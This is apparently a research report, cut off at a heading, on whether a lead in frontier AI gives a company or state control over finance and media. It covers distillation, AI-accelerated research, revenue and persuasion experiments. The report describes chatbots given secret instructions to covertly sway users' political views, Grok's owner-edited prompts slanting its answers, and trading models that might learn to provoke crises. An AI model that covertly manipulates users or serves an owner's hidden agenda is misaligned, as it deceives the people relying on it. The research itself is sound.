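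Outsiders seldom know how long a lab has used a model internally before releasing it. Google gave partners Gemini 4 Argon about two weeks before its public release, but may have used it internally for longer. A lab with a large lead would also have good reasons to keep it secret, and that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to agree on limits. The public record therefore can't rule out a much larger gap between the labs' internal models. But such a gap is unlikely to have lasted long, because a company that was secretly a year ahead would probably not keep letting competitors overtake its products.

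### How followers catch up

Copying a method usually takes less work than discovering it. When a lab publishes a method, anyone can use it. Even a secret method may not stay exclusive for long, as DeepSeek showed when it quickly followed OpenAI's o1 with a similar model.

Researchers who change jobs take know-how with them, which probably helps keep the American labs close in capability. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Movement between countries mostly favours the leader, the United States. Segal reports that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented ones. Wang says many Chinese researchers go to America for the higher pay, the compute and the colleagues.

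Espionage could close a gap faster than anything else. A thief who copied a finished model's parameters would have an equal model the same day. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that spying would make any advantage short-lived. But a stolen model doesn't come with the compute to run millions of copies or the staff to build its successor, so the thief could fall behind again within months. Theft would help most if the stolen model could itself do the research needed to build a successor.

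Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model's owner has already paid to find out how to get good answers. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competitors.

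On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). At talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

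Outsiders have trouble proving that a particular model was distilled from another. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected GLM-5.2 of being distilled from two American models, and that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains its progress. A company representative attributed Kimi K3's gains to original changes in the model's architecture, according to 佘's Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026). The commentary adds that Moonshot improved the model again after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation.

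That is fair evidence that Chinese progress isn't all distillation. It doesn't show how much of it is, since a company can invent a better architecture and still train it on answers from another company's model, including answers collected before the defences were in place. It seems clear that distillation can bring a follower close to the models a leader sells but can't transfer abilities the leader keeps in-house.

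Open release limits how far behind anyone need be. Once Moonshot publishes Kimi's parameters, any company with enough hardware, including American ones, can build on the model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. Dangerous abilities spread too. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users, and it turned them into working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each.

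Because of these channels, a large lead in compute has produced only a small lead in models. But a follower that relies on them always arrives second. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, it adds that closed labs may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which a company with few paying customers can't do on the same scale.

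### AI that does AI research

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said in February that progress might accelerate dramatically if AI systems began to speed up AI research. By November there was evidence that AI systems had begun to do this.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

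This is the best outside evidence available, because METR saw data that the public can't see. But readers can check little of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. AI is also strongest on well-specified tasks, so the overall pace of research may not have doubled. And we can't tell from an estimate for one company whether its lead is growing, unless we also know how much its rivals have sped up.

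In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

OpenAI was evaluating its own systems, and its researchers chose which tasks to hand over. That choice could bias the trend in either direction, because researchers may have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, or may have grown more ambitious and handed over harder ones. Completing 46% of such tasks also doesn't make research 46% faster, since people still have to decide what to try and check the results. If AI did half of all the work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast.

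The work that remains may be the hardest to automate. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, with one attempt each and no human help. None reliably met Epoch's standards, and the models did worst at open-ended work such as designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, which suggests followers who depend on them get less research help than the benchmark gap implies.

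Money and compute add to the leader's advantage. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which few competitors could afford for a whole staff. But the leading labs sell many of the models they use in their own research, so a follower can buy some of the speed-up, although the leader gains most from models it doesn't sell.

### The argument over an intelligence explosion

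A single doubling of speed would widen a lead only slowly, but an intelligence explosion could widen it very fast. In *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill argue for expecting one. They describe three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips and helps build more chip factories. A company can run improved software at once on chips it already owns, so a software explosion could start suddenly and would by default concentrate power in one company or country. An explosion that also depended on factories would start more slowly and involve many countries and industries, and China's manufacturing strength would matter much more.

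Much of the disagreement about software comes down to one number, often written as *r*. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that a model twice as capable does twice as much research a month. Better models then speed up the work, but each new improvement is harder to find than the last. The number *r* is how many times capability doubles when the total research effort so far doubles:

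- If *r* is 2, each doubling of capability takes about 70% as long as the one before, and progress keeps accelerating.
- If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time.
- If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the explosion fizzles out.

Nobody has measured *r* for a fully automated lab, because none exists. Estimates based on past software progress cover a period when people did the research and their supply of chips kept growing, so these estimates may not apply to an automated lab.

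The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the hypothesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025). His main reasons are that good ideas become harder to find, that a process can go only as fast as its slowest essential step, and that physical resources set limits. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess. Chip-making is an example of ideas becoming harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

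Rendall and colleagues consider Thorstad's paper possibly one of the two strongest pieces against the hypothesis. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's *The dynamics of intelligence explosions* (2026), among other works, in support of it, and think the heavy use of AI coding agents is arguably an early stage of the process. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The survey shows that the hypothesis is not fringe, but AI experts have no track record in forecasting such an event.

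The 2026 evidence weakens the simplest sceptical claim, that AI would contribute little to its own improvement, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's main objections. Even if *r* is well below 1, research can double in speed when AI takes over the easier half of the work, and then slow down again. Bogaart and colleagues note that Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the previous trend but call this just one data point. Several speed-ups in a row, each at least as large as the last, would be better evidence if they happened in a lab that had already automated most of its research and was not adding chips much faster than before. Until then, an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility but not an established trend. Slow adoption across the economy limits what a leader can do with better AI, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion inside a lab.

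### A worked example

The following example uses invented speeds. It measures progress in months at the old pace, or what either developer used to achieve in a month.

Suppose a leader starts three months ahead, and its AI research then doubles in speed while the follower's stays the same. Over a year the leader makes 24 months of progress at the original pace and the follower makes 12, so the gap grows from 3 months to 15, which is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level. Raschka's method would show a gap of only seven and a half months, because it measures how long ago the leader passed the follower's present level, and the leader has been moving twice as fast.

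Now let the follower copy. Each month the leader makes one month of progress more than the follower does. If the follower manages to copy half of that extra progress, the gap after a year is 9 months instead of 15. In practice older advances leak too, so it is more realistic to let the follower copy a share of everything the leader has and it lacks:

| Share of the gap copied each month | Gap after one year | Where the gap settles |
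|---|---|---|
| None | 15 months | It keeps growing |
| 10% | 7.3 months | 9 months |
| 25% | 3 months | 3 months |
| 50% | 1 month | 1 month |

If a follower copies any fixed share of the gap each month, the gap eventually stops growing, because a larger gap leaves more to copy. A follower that copies a quarter of the gap each month can keep pace with a leader whose own work advances twice as fast. The past two years may have looked roughly like this, with the leaders spending far more and the followers staying a few months behind.

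In an intelligence explosion, the same rate of copying would no longer hold the gap at 3 months, because the leader's speed would keep rising. Suppose that speed doubles again after six months, to four times the old pace. At the end of the year, the gap is 27 months without copying, or about 8 months if copying closes a quarter of it each month. The leader could widen the gap further by keeping its best models in-house, where nobody can distil them, but it would lose some of the revenue that pays for its chips.

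## Whether an AI lead gives control over wealth and finance

A developer with better models than its rivals would still need a way to turn them into power over money. A company or country could control finance in at least three senses: owning a large share of the world's wealth, moving markets by predicting prices better than anyone else, or running systems that banks and payment networks can't do without.

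### Owning the wealth

A lead makes a developer rich if customers need its models and can't get anything as good elsewhere. Investors are already betting heavily on this. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each, and they closed that day at $97.17. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion at that price. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) used the same closing price, so the two figures must rest on different share counts. Apple, the most valuable company, was worth $5.1 trillion.

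Many people who never chose to buy shares in AI companies now depend on them financially. In the summer of 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to AI and that a third of American wealth depended on those stocks. Politicians have a reason not to hurt the industry, since a strict rule could cost voters some of their savings. This gives AI companies influence, but it protects all of them, not just the leader.

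Investors can also change their minds about what an AI company is worth. Anthropic's value fell from $2.01 trillion shortly before noon on its first day of trading to $1.75 trillion at the close. ABC News reported that some investors were already nervous about volatile markets and a possible AI bubble.

On 4 December, news that OpenAI's revenue had stalled helped push shares in Nvidia down 8% and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, down 12%. Forlini (2026) added in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that Anthropic's shares were still 45% above their offer price.

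For now, finance has more power over the labs than they have over it. OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash this year, and Forlini cites a report that it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target valuation. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is about 11 years of revenue at its October rate. Investors can't easily outvote Anthropic's founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters (Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)), but they can refuse to invest more.

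### Which companies keep the profits

How much a lead is worth depends on how easily customers can go elsewhere. A 2026 policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compares the parts of the AI industry. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* finds models more contested than the chips and cloud services they run on:

| Layer | How concentrated it is | What could keep rivals out |
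|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors in 2023 | High fixed costs, long development times, software built around existing chips |
| Cloud computing | Three providers had 74% of the market in 2023 | The cost of data centres, and of moving to another provider |
| Models | Eight developers offer the best quality available at some price, up from two three years earlier | Data from users, AI that improves itself, selective access to the best models |
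| Applications | Varies by product, with a risk that one firm captures a key use | Customer lock-in, default settings, bundling with other software |

Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers working on language models rose from 9 to 47, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. A developer typically stays among the best for only a few months. Customers' total bills may still rise, because AI agents use far more computation per task than chatbots do.

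Anthropic's accounts show the effect of pressure from both competitors and suppliers. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its growth over the quarter, and that it made an operating loss of $567 million. The company blamed the loss mainly on compute bought at short notice, which cost much more than compute under long contracts. It would have made a profit without the $2 billion in charges it recorded for matching employees' donations.

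Competition passes most of the value of an invention to customers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of the value their innovations created. AI developers might keep more, but they would need some way to stop rivals from selling nearly the same thing for less.

The OECD worries that they may find one. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing, build models and sell applications, so they can favour their own products at every stage. Developers can also restrict who gets their best models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a preview of its Mythos model only to a chosen group of organisations, citing the security risk from the model's hacking abilities. A developer could restrict access in the same way to favour its own businesses. Banks with early access to a much better model could also gain an edge over those without it.

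Governments can restrict even a company with a near-monopoly. Nvidia dominates the most concentrated part of the industry, yet the US government decides which chips it may sell to China, and in December a Senate committee questioned its chief executive in public.

### How far the labs are from a tenth of the world economy

Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, and OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November. A run rate extends recent revenue to a full year. Forlini warns that companies calculate run rates in different ways, and OpenAI would not explain its method. The two figures add up to about $131 billion, or about 0.1% of annual world output, which is roughly $120 trillion.

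The table shows how fast the two companies' combined revenue would have to grow to reach larger shares of world output, assuming for simplicity that output stays at its present size.

| Share of world output | Revenue needed | Multiple of today's revenue | Yearly growth to get there in 5 years | Yearly growth to get there in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | 9 | 56% | 25% |
| 10% | $12 trillion | 92 | 147% | 57% |

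The labs have been growing faster than any of these rates. You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI’s most important number* that the labs' combined revenue run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. Growth has slowed since. The run rate took about three months to rise from $105 billion to $131 billion, a pace that would multiply revenue by 2.4 in a year. At that pace, the labs' revenue would reach 1% of world output in about two and a half years and 10% in about five.

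It looks plausible that the labs' revenue could reach 1% of world output. Amazon's was already about 0.6% in 2025, though Amazon doesn't control the world's finances. But 10% would be $12 trillion, more than the yearly output of any country except the United States and China. Workers' pay makes up about half of world output, so the labs would need revenue equal to about a fifth of all pay. To earn that, they would have to sell AI that does a large part of the work people are now paid for, not just software that makes people somewhat more productive.

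Comparing revenue with output also overstates the labs' share of the economy. World output includes only the value that each business adds, while a lab's revenue includes money that it pays to chip-makers and cloud companies. The $131 billion is split between two rivals, neither of which could use the other's share.

### Beating the markets

A trader who predicts prices better than others can buy before prices rise and sell before they fall. The best-known example is the Medallion fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies. The fund was trading on computer predictions decades before today's AI. Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) puts its average return at 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018, and its trading profits at more than $100 billion.

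This made a few people extremely rich, but $100 billion would cover little more than two years of OpenAI's current cash use. The firm kept the fund to around $10 billion because big orders push up the price of what the trader is buying. A better predictor would have the same problem. It could trade in more markets at once, but its profits in each would shrink as its trades made prices more accurate.

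If a lab's models could already beat the markets on a large scale, the lab would have little need to raise money from investors. A lab could, however, run a smaller trading operation without outsiders knowing.

Disrupting markets is easier than controlling them. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, automated selling helped drive American share prices down by about 9%, before they recovered most of the loss within minutes. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models might take the same positions and sell at the same time. It also said that a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

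Such a model could do a lot of damage, but that would not give its owner control of the market. Exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades, as they did after the flash crash, and regulators would investigate a firm that kept profiting from crises. A leader that wanted to rule through trading would first have to deal with both.

### Running what banks depend on

A supplier has power over a bank that can't operate without it and can't replace it quickly. The supplier can raise its prices or threaten to cut the bank off. Banks already depend on cloud computing companies in this way. On 20 October 2025, a fault at an Amazon data centre hub in Virginia disrupted services around the world, including Lloyds Bank in Britain and the American payment app Venmo.

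Financial regulators have mostly treated this as a risk of accidents. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, examined banks' reliance on a few AI suppliers in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. It found that authorities were still at an early stage of tracking this reliance. The next month, European regulators named 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial system and put them under direct supervision. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. In January 2026, the British parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the country's financial authorities for taking a wait-and-see approach to AI and asked them to run AI-specific stress tests.

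A 2024 British survey also found more dependence on cloud companies than on model developers. The top three cloud providers made up 73% of those that financial firms named, compared with 44% for the top three model providers. A bank can usually switch models more easily than it can move its records to a different cloud. That may change as banks give AI agents more work. The OECD notes that security matters more as agents get deeper access to a company's systems, and that this could make switching harder.

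Threatening to cut off a service doesn't guarantee obedience. When Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business in March 2022, cards from Russian banks kept working inside Russia because the country had built its own payment system after sanctions in 2014. An AI lab that threatened to cut off a country's banks would give every other customer a reason to find an alternative, and the lab's own government could order it to restore the service.

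Governments are in a stronger position, since they can give such orders. In 2022 Western governments shut several large Russian banks out of SWIFT, the main messaging network for international payments, and froze much of the Russian central bank's foreign reserves. This hurt Russia but did not make it end the war in Ukraine. Control of financial systems lets a state do serious harm, and AI could add to that power, but so far it has fallen well short of letting a state control a determined opponent.

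### Why better models may not bring power quickly

All these routes depend on a leader being able to put better AI to use quickly. Critics of the idea that AI is a race reply that power comes from using a technology widely, which takes much longer than inventing it. This objection applies to armies and news media as much as to banks.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through their whole economy, and that inventing it or dominating the newest industry matters less. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. It had spread new ways of making machines and interchangeable parts across many industries, and had trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to use them. In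 the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, Ding argues, because American businesses adopted computers more widely.

If Ding is right, China's emphasis on adoption could matter more than its distance from the frontier. The United States does not lead on every measure of adoption. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* cites a Microsoft estimate that ranked the country 24th in the share of people using generative AI in late 2025, with the United Arab Emirates and Singapore among the leaders. Counting users is a crude measure, though, because it doesn't distinguish between someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and a company that automates its accounts.

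Companies' adoption of AI was still shallow at that point. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, only 7% were using AI significantly and 27% weren't using it at all. Firms most often blamed their limited use on a lack of AI skills. In March 2026 Jerome Powell, then head of the US Federal Reserve, said that the effects of generative AI had barely begun to show in the economy.

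Economists disagree widely about the size of those effects. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. Anthropic, which has an interest in a high figure, estimated in late 2025 that existing models could add 1.8% a year to labour productivity growth. Acemoglu's estimate relied on studies of much weaker AI, so it is a poor guide to the possible effects of agents that finish a day's work on their own.

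AI could improve quickly and still be adopted slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast the transformation happens. In medicine, for example, they note that AI may find new drugs much faster, but each drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes endanger people.

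Better and cheaper models don't remove this delay by themselves. The OECD thinks large productivity gains will probably require companies to build AI into their core business, which means reorganising work and investing in data and skills, and it warns that these changes may come slowly. CFR notes that some firms may also put off investing because the technology is changing so quickly. Fast progress at the frontier could therefore slow adoption for a while.

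### If AI could replace workers outright

The main reply is that these delays arise because employees have to learn new tools and managers have to rearrange jobs. An AI that could do a whole job would require much less of this, because a company could give it work as it would a new remote employee. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that such "drop-in remote workers" would be far easier to adopt than chatbots, so the economic effects might arrive in a jump.

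Existing companies wouldn't have to change, because new ones could start with AI doing nearly all the work and take their customers. A lab could also found such companies itself instead of selling its best model, as the Omega Team does in Tegmark's story. Past technologies offer little guidance here, because in all of Ding's cases people had to learn to use the new machines, which couldn't learn the job themselves.

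The reply is strong for work that people do entirely on computers, which includes much of finance. It is weaker where the delay comes from law or the physical world. An AI-run bank would still need a licence, a new drug would still have to be tested on patients, and new power stations would still take years to build. Voters would probably also demand limits if millions of people lost their jobs. So far there is little sign of replacement on that scale. The Council on Foreign Relations cites research by the Dallas Federal Reserve, which found that jobs in the tenth of American industries most exposed to AI had fallen by 1% since late 2022, while total employment had grown by about 2.5%.

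Whether an AI lead gives control depends on how long adoption takes compared with how long the lead lasts. Suppose a lab is three months ahead and its customers need three years to reorganise around a new model. Its rivals will have matched that model long before the customers finish, and competition will have driven down the price. If AI workers could start within days, a lab with a year's lead could enter many industries before anyone could match it, provided it had enough compute to run all those workers and a government willing to let it.

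## Whether an AI lead gives control over media and information

The slow adoption that limits a leader's power over finance is less of an obstacle in media. More than a billion people already use AI assistants, and nobody has to reorganise a company before believing an answer. A leading developer could influence what people believe in five ways:

- answering their questions, which means choosing which facts to mention
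- ranking and summarising the news
- persuading people one at a time in conversation
- producing articles, posts and messages in bulk
- owning the platform that carries all of this

A better model helps most where people have to choose the developer's assistant, such as when they ask it questions or argue with it. Producing text in bulk doesn't require a lead. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people in which messages from openly available models changed readers' views, even on polarised policies such as a ban on assault weapons. Most platforms belong to companies that built them before the current AI boom, or to people who bought them, as Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X.

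### How many people get information from AI

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by 2 November 2026, according to an OpenAI product lead cited by the research firm Sacra. Alphabet announced in late October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, the trade site PPC Land reported. The figures are not directly comparable because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people use both apps. Google also puts AI answers into its search engine, where its AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users by mid-2026, according to The Decoder.

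Far fewer people use these assistants for news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people across 48 countries and territories use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call AI their main source. By comparison, 54% get news from social media and video networks, 52% from television and 51% from news organisations' sites and apps, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Use for news is higher among the youngest adults, at 17%, but Press Gazette notes it is not rising in Britain or the United States.

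About a third of people who get news from chatbots ask them to summarise it, and a third ask whether a source is reliable. The chatbots' answers about reliability can affect how much people trust every other outlet. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news, but only 4% often clicked through to the source.

Politics makes up a small share of what people ask AI assistants. According to Anthropic, elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with its assistant, Claude, in one week of September 2026, six weeks before the midterm elections. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%. But if each of ChatGPT's weekly users had one conversation a week and 0.5% of those were about elections, that would still be six million conversations a week.

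### How persuasive chatbots are in experiments

Two large studies in 2025 found that a short conversation can change political views. For *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, David Rand and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Each person talked for about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him on a 100-point scale, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. People who already agreed with their chatbot barely moved. Rand's team found similar effects in Canada and Poland, and the effects were larger than those of typical video adverts. But participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes.

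In the other, much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The average conversation moved people about nine points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Telling the model to use many facts and pieces of evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found no clear gain from tailoring, and none from interaction, whereas in the larger study a conversation persuaded people 41–52% more than a written message did.

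The result most relevant to the race is that bigger models were only slightly more persuasive, with ten times more computing power adding about 1.6 points of persuasion. A small open-weight model became as persuasive as one version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o once a second model picked its most persuasive replies. Extra training mattered more than size, so a company with better training methods might gain an edge. But a company a few months behind the leader would probably have models that are nearly as persuasive.

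AI is now also better at persuasion than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

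| Human persuaders | How far they moved people | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Most of AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at human speed, its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. This advantage applies to text, and the experiments don't show how AI would do against a friend, doctor or politician speaking in person.

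Conversations with AI can change what people do as well as what they think. In the same project, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as the canvassers did, relative to a control group, although each donor could give at most a £1 bonus. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, so a chatbot that changes someone's opinion won't necessarily change their vote.

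The persuasive effects of these conversations fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, when researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders had become too small to detect. Anyone who wanted to keep a population persuaded this way would have to keep having the conversations.

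AI models tend to be less accurate when they are more persuasive. When one version of GPT-4o was told to pack in facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of persuasiveness than its cause, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. But in the 2026 study, whether people suspected a persuader of lying had almost nothing to do with how much it got wrong.

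### What happens in ordinary use

All these experiments paid people to sit through a political argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether an assistant could persuade people who were using it for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

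The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open argument about the same policy moved the opinions of people who had used the ordinary chatbot by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the secret campaign would shift the result by about 1 percentage point and the open argument by about 21.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. But the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among users who did encounter it, so rarity isn't the full explanation. A passing mention in a conversation about something else is also much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

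This is the best evidence on secret persuasion so far, and it should considerably lower estimates based on the survey experiments. The researchers picked an issue on which few Americans have firm views, so opinions on candidates and abortion would probably be harder to change. But they also gave the chatbot restrained instructions and didn't train it to persuade. A determined company could give stronger instructions and train its chatbot to persuade, and could keep this up for years, though it would run a greater risk of discovery.

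### Owners and states that shaped the answers

The best-documented case of an owner's influence is Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI built into X. Its developers can change its behaviour through the system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts how, in February 2025, users found that a new instruction had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee. In May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

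In July, after another change to its instructions, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" (Fortune, 2025). The New York Times then asked Grok 41 political questions under successive system prompts (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). So xAI could steer the model, but not precisely. The same month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI rewrote the instructions to stop this.

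xAI's encyclopedia, Grokipedia, gives a more mixed picture. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a language classifier to compare its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. About nine in ten Republican biographies read as though a more conservative author had written them, but only about half of the Democratic ones did. The shift depended on ideology, with conservatives moving right and the most liberal politicians moving left. Republicans whose races Musk's political fund had spent money on got no detectable extra help. The classifier can't reliably distinguish taking a politician's side from describing their positions, so some of the shift may come from fuller descriptions.

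A chatbot's slant can also depend on who is asking. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations in which simulated users revealed their politics before asking a question. On abortion, OpenAI's model agreed with every kind of user, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Grok accommodated only conservatives. An earlier version of Grok had accommodated liberals too, and a test of its average position would have missed the change. Unlike newspaper readers, who can all see the same front page, chatbot users see only their own answers.

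State control is more systematic. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass a security assessment before public release. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The five American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were also false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

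The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, which makes censorship a better explanation than weak technology. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't prove the rules caused the refusals, and they tested models from 2023 and early 2025. They also found that Chinese models refused many questions in English, so foreign users may be getting some of the same censorship.

Answers also differ in this way outside China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models very often refused to answer questions about political figures when asked in Russian. In a study that Timoneda cites, even Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English.

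An owner or a state can clearly shape a model's answers. It is much less certain how often this happens, because the known cases at xAI are the ones somebody noticed.

### From influence to control

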